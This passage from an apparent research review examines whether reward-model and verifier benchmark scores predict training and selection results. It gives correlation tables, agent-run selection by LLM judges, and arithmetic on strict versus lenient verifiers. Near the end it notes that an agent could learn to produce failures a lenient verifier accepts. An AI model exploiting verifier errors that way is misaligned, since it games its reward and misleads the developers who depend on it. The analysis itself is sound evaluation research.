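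They also give confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy, which are narrow because the benchmark has 2,830 pairs. These intervals do not show whether the link between accuracy and results would hold for other reward models. The ranges below address that question using a standard approximation that treats the reward models in each study as a random sample.

| Predictor | Use | Reward models | Correlation | 95% range |
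|---|---|---|---|---|
| **RewardBench 2** | best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| **RewardBench 2** | PPO | 17 | 0.72 (calculated) | 0.36 to 0.89 |
| **RewardBench 2, without the deliberately bad models** | PPO | 14 | −0.72 (calculated) | −0.91 to −0.31 |
| **PPE, accuracy on human votes** | DPO | 9 | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| **Reward variance** | reinforcement learning | 6 | 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.98 |
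| **HelpSteer3, accuracy** | reinforcement learning | 7 | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
| **HelpSteer3, F-Score** | reinforcement learning | 7 | 0.95 | 0.68 to 0.99 |
| **Personalized RewardBench** | best-of-16 | 6 | 0.26 (ranks) | −0.70 to 0.88 |
| **Personalized RewardBench** | PPO | 6 | 0.37 (ranks) | −0.63 to 0.91 |

Only the 113-model result is precise. Even these ranges are too narrow, because researchers choose their reward models rather than drawing them at random. The two PPO results for RewardBench 2 share some reward models, yet their ranges do not overlap.

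### Choosing among agent runs

All the studies so far grade written answers. Han and colleagues tested selection with recorded agent runs from SkillTV-Bench. They sampled up to ten runs of the same task, had a judge accept or reject each, and picked at random from the accepted runs. They did this eight times for each of 14 tasks. A single run succeeded 22.9% of the time.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Success when choosing from ten runs |
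|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | 47.8% | 22.3% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a rubric** | 53.2% | 38.4% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 56.0% | 29.5% |
| **Claude as an agent that can inspect files** | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| **Majority vote of several judges** | 57.6% | 31.3% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 58.6% | 28.6% |
| **Claude as an agent with refined instructions** | 63.4% | 45.5% |

The judges with the highest and lowest balanced accuracy were also the best and worst at selection, but the five in between didn't follow this pattern. For example, Claude with a rubric had the second-lowest balanced accuracy but the second-best selection results. The correlation across all seven judges is about 0.70, with a range from −0.11 to 0.95.

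One reason for the mismatch is that selection depends only on telling apart runs of the same task. Balanced accuracy over the whole set also gives more weight to tasks with more runs, while Han and colleagues weight all tasks equally when they measure selection.

A change that improves accuracy can also make selection worse. The first version of the agent's inspection instructions raised its accuracy from 43.8% to 50.8%, but its success at choosing from ten runs fell from 33.9% to 30.4%. Later versions improved both.

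These differences are uncertain because there are only 14 tasks. With eight repeats of each task, the refined agent got 51 of 112 selections right and Claude with a rubric got 43. That lead of eight equals one additional task answered correctly in every repeat.

### Training agents

No published study seems to have trained the same agent with several verifiers that have different benchmark scores and compared the results. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cover selecting from stored runs, not improving the agent. It is therefore unknown whether a high score on AgentRewardBench, CUAVerifierBench or OSReward leads to a better-trained agent.

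The results on written answers give reasons to doubt a simple link between benchmark scores and later results. Razin and colleagues' argument applies to verifiers that only accept or reject, for which the reward variance on a task is a × (1 − a), where a is the share of attempts accepted. If a verifier rejects every attempt, the variance is zero and the agent learns nothing from that task. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at each task, with a 10% chance of success each time. A perfect verifier accepts at least one attempt on 57% of such tasks. A verifier that never accepts failures but rejects 31% of successes, roughly the Universal Verifier's false negative rate, accepts at least one on only 44%. In reinforcement learning, a strict verifier therefore leaves more of the difficult tasks without a training signal.

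A lenient verifier's rewards vary widely, but much of that variance is misleading. Sun and colleagues estimate that even a modest reinforcement-learning run needs 51,200 verdicts. If the agent succeeds on 10% of attempts and the verifiers make errors at their OSReward rates, Claude Opus 4.8 would reward slightly more failures than successes, while Qwen3-VL-30B would reward about 24,700 failures and 5,100 successes. These totals assume that the agent's success rate and mistakes stay the same during training. If the agent learned to produce more of the failures that the verifier accepts, the share of misplaced rewards would rise, and a benchmark built from a fixed set of runs would not detect the change.

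The number of verdicts also limits which verifiers a developer can practically use. The Universal Verifier makes 65 model calls to judge a typical run, so 51,200 verdicts would take more than three million calls. A study comparing ten verifiers would need ten training runs and about half a million verdicts, but would produce only ten data points.
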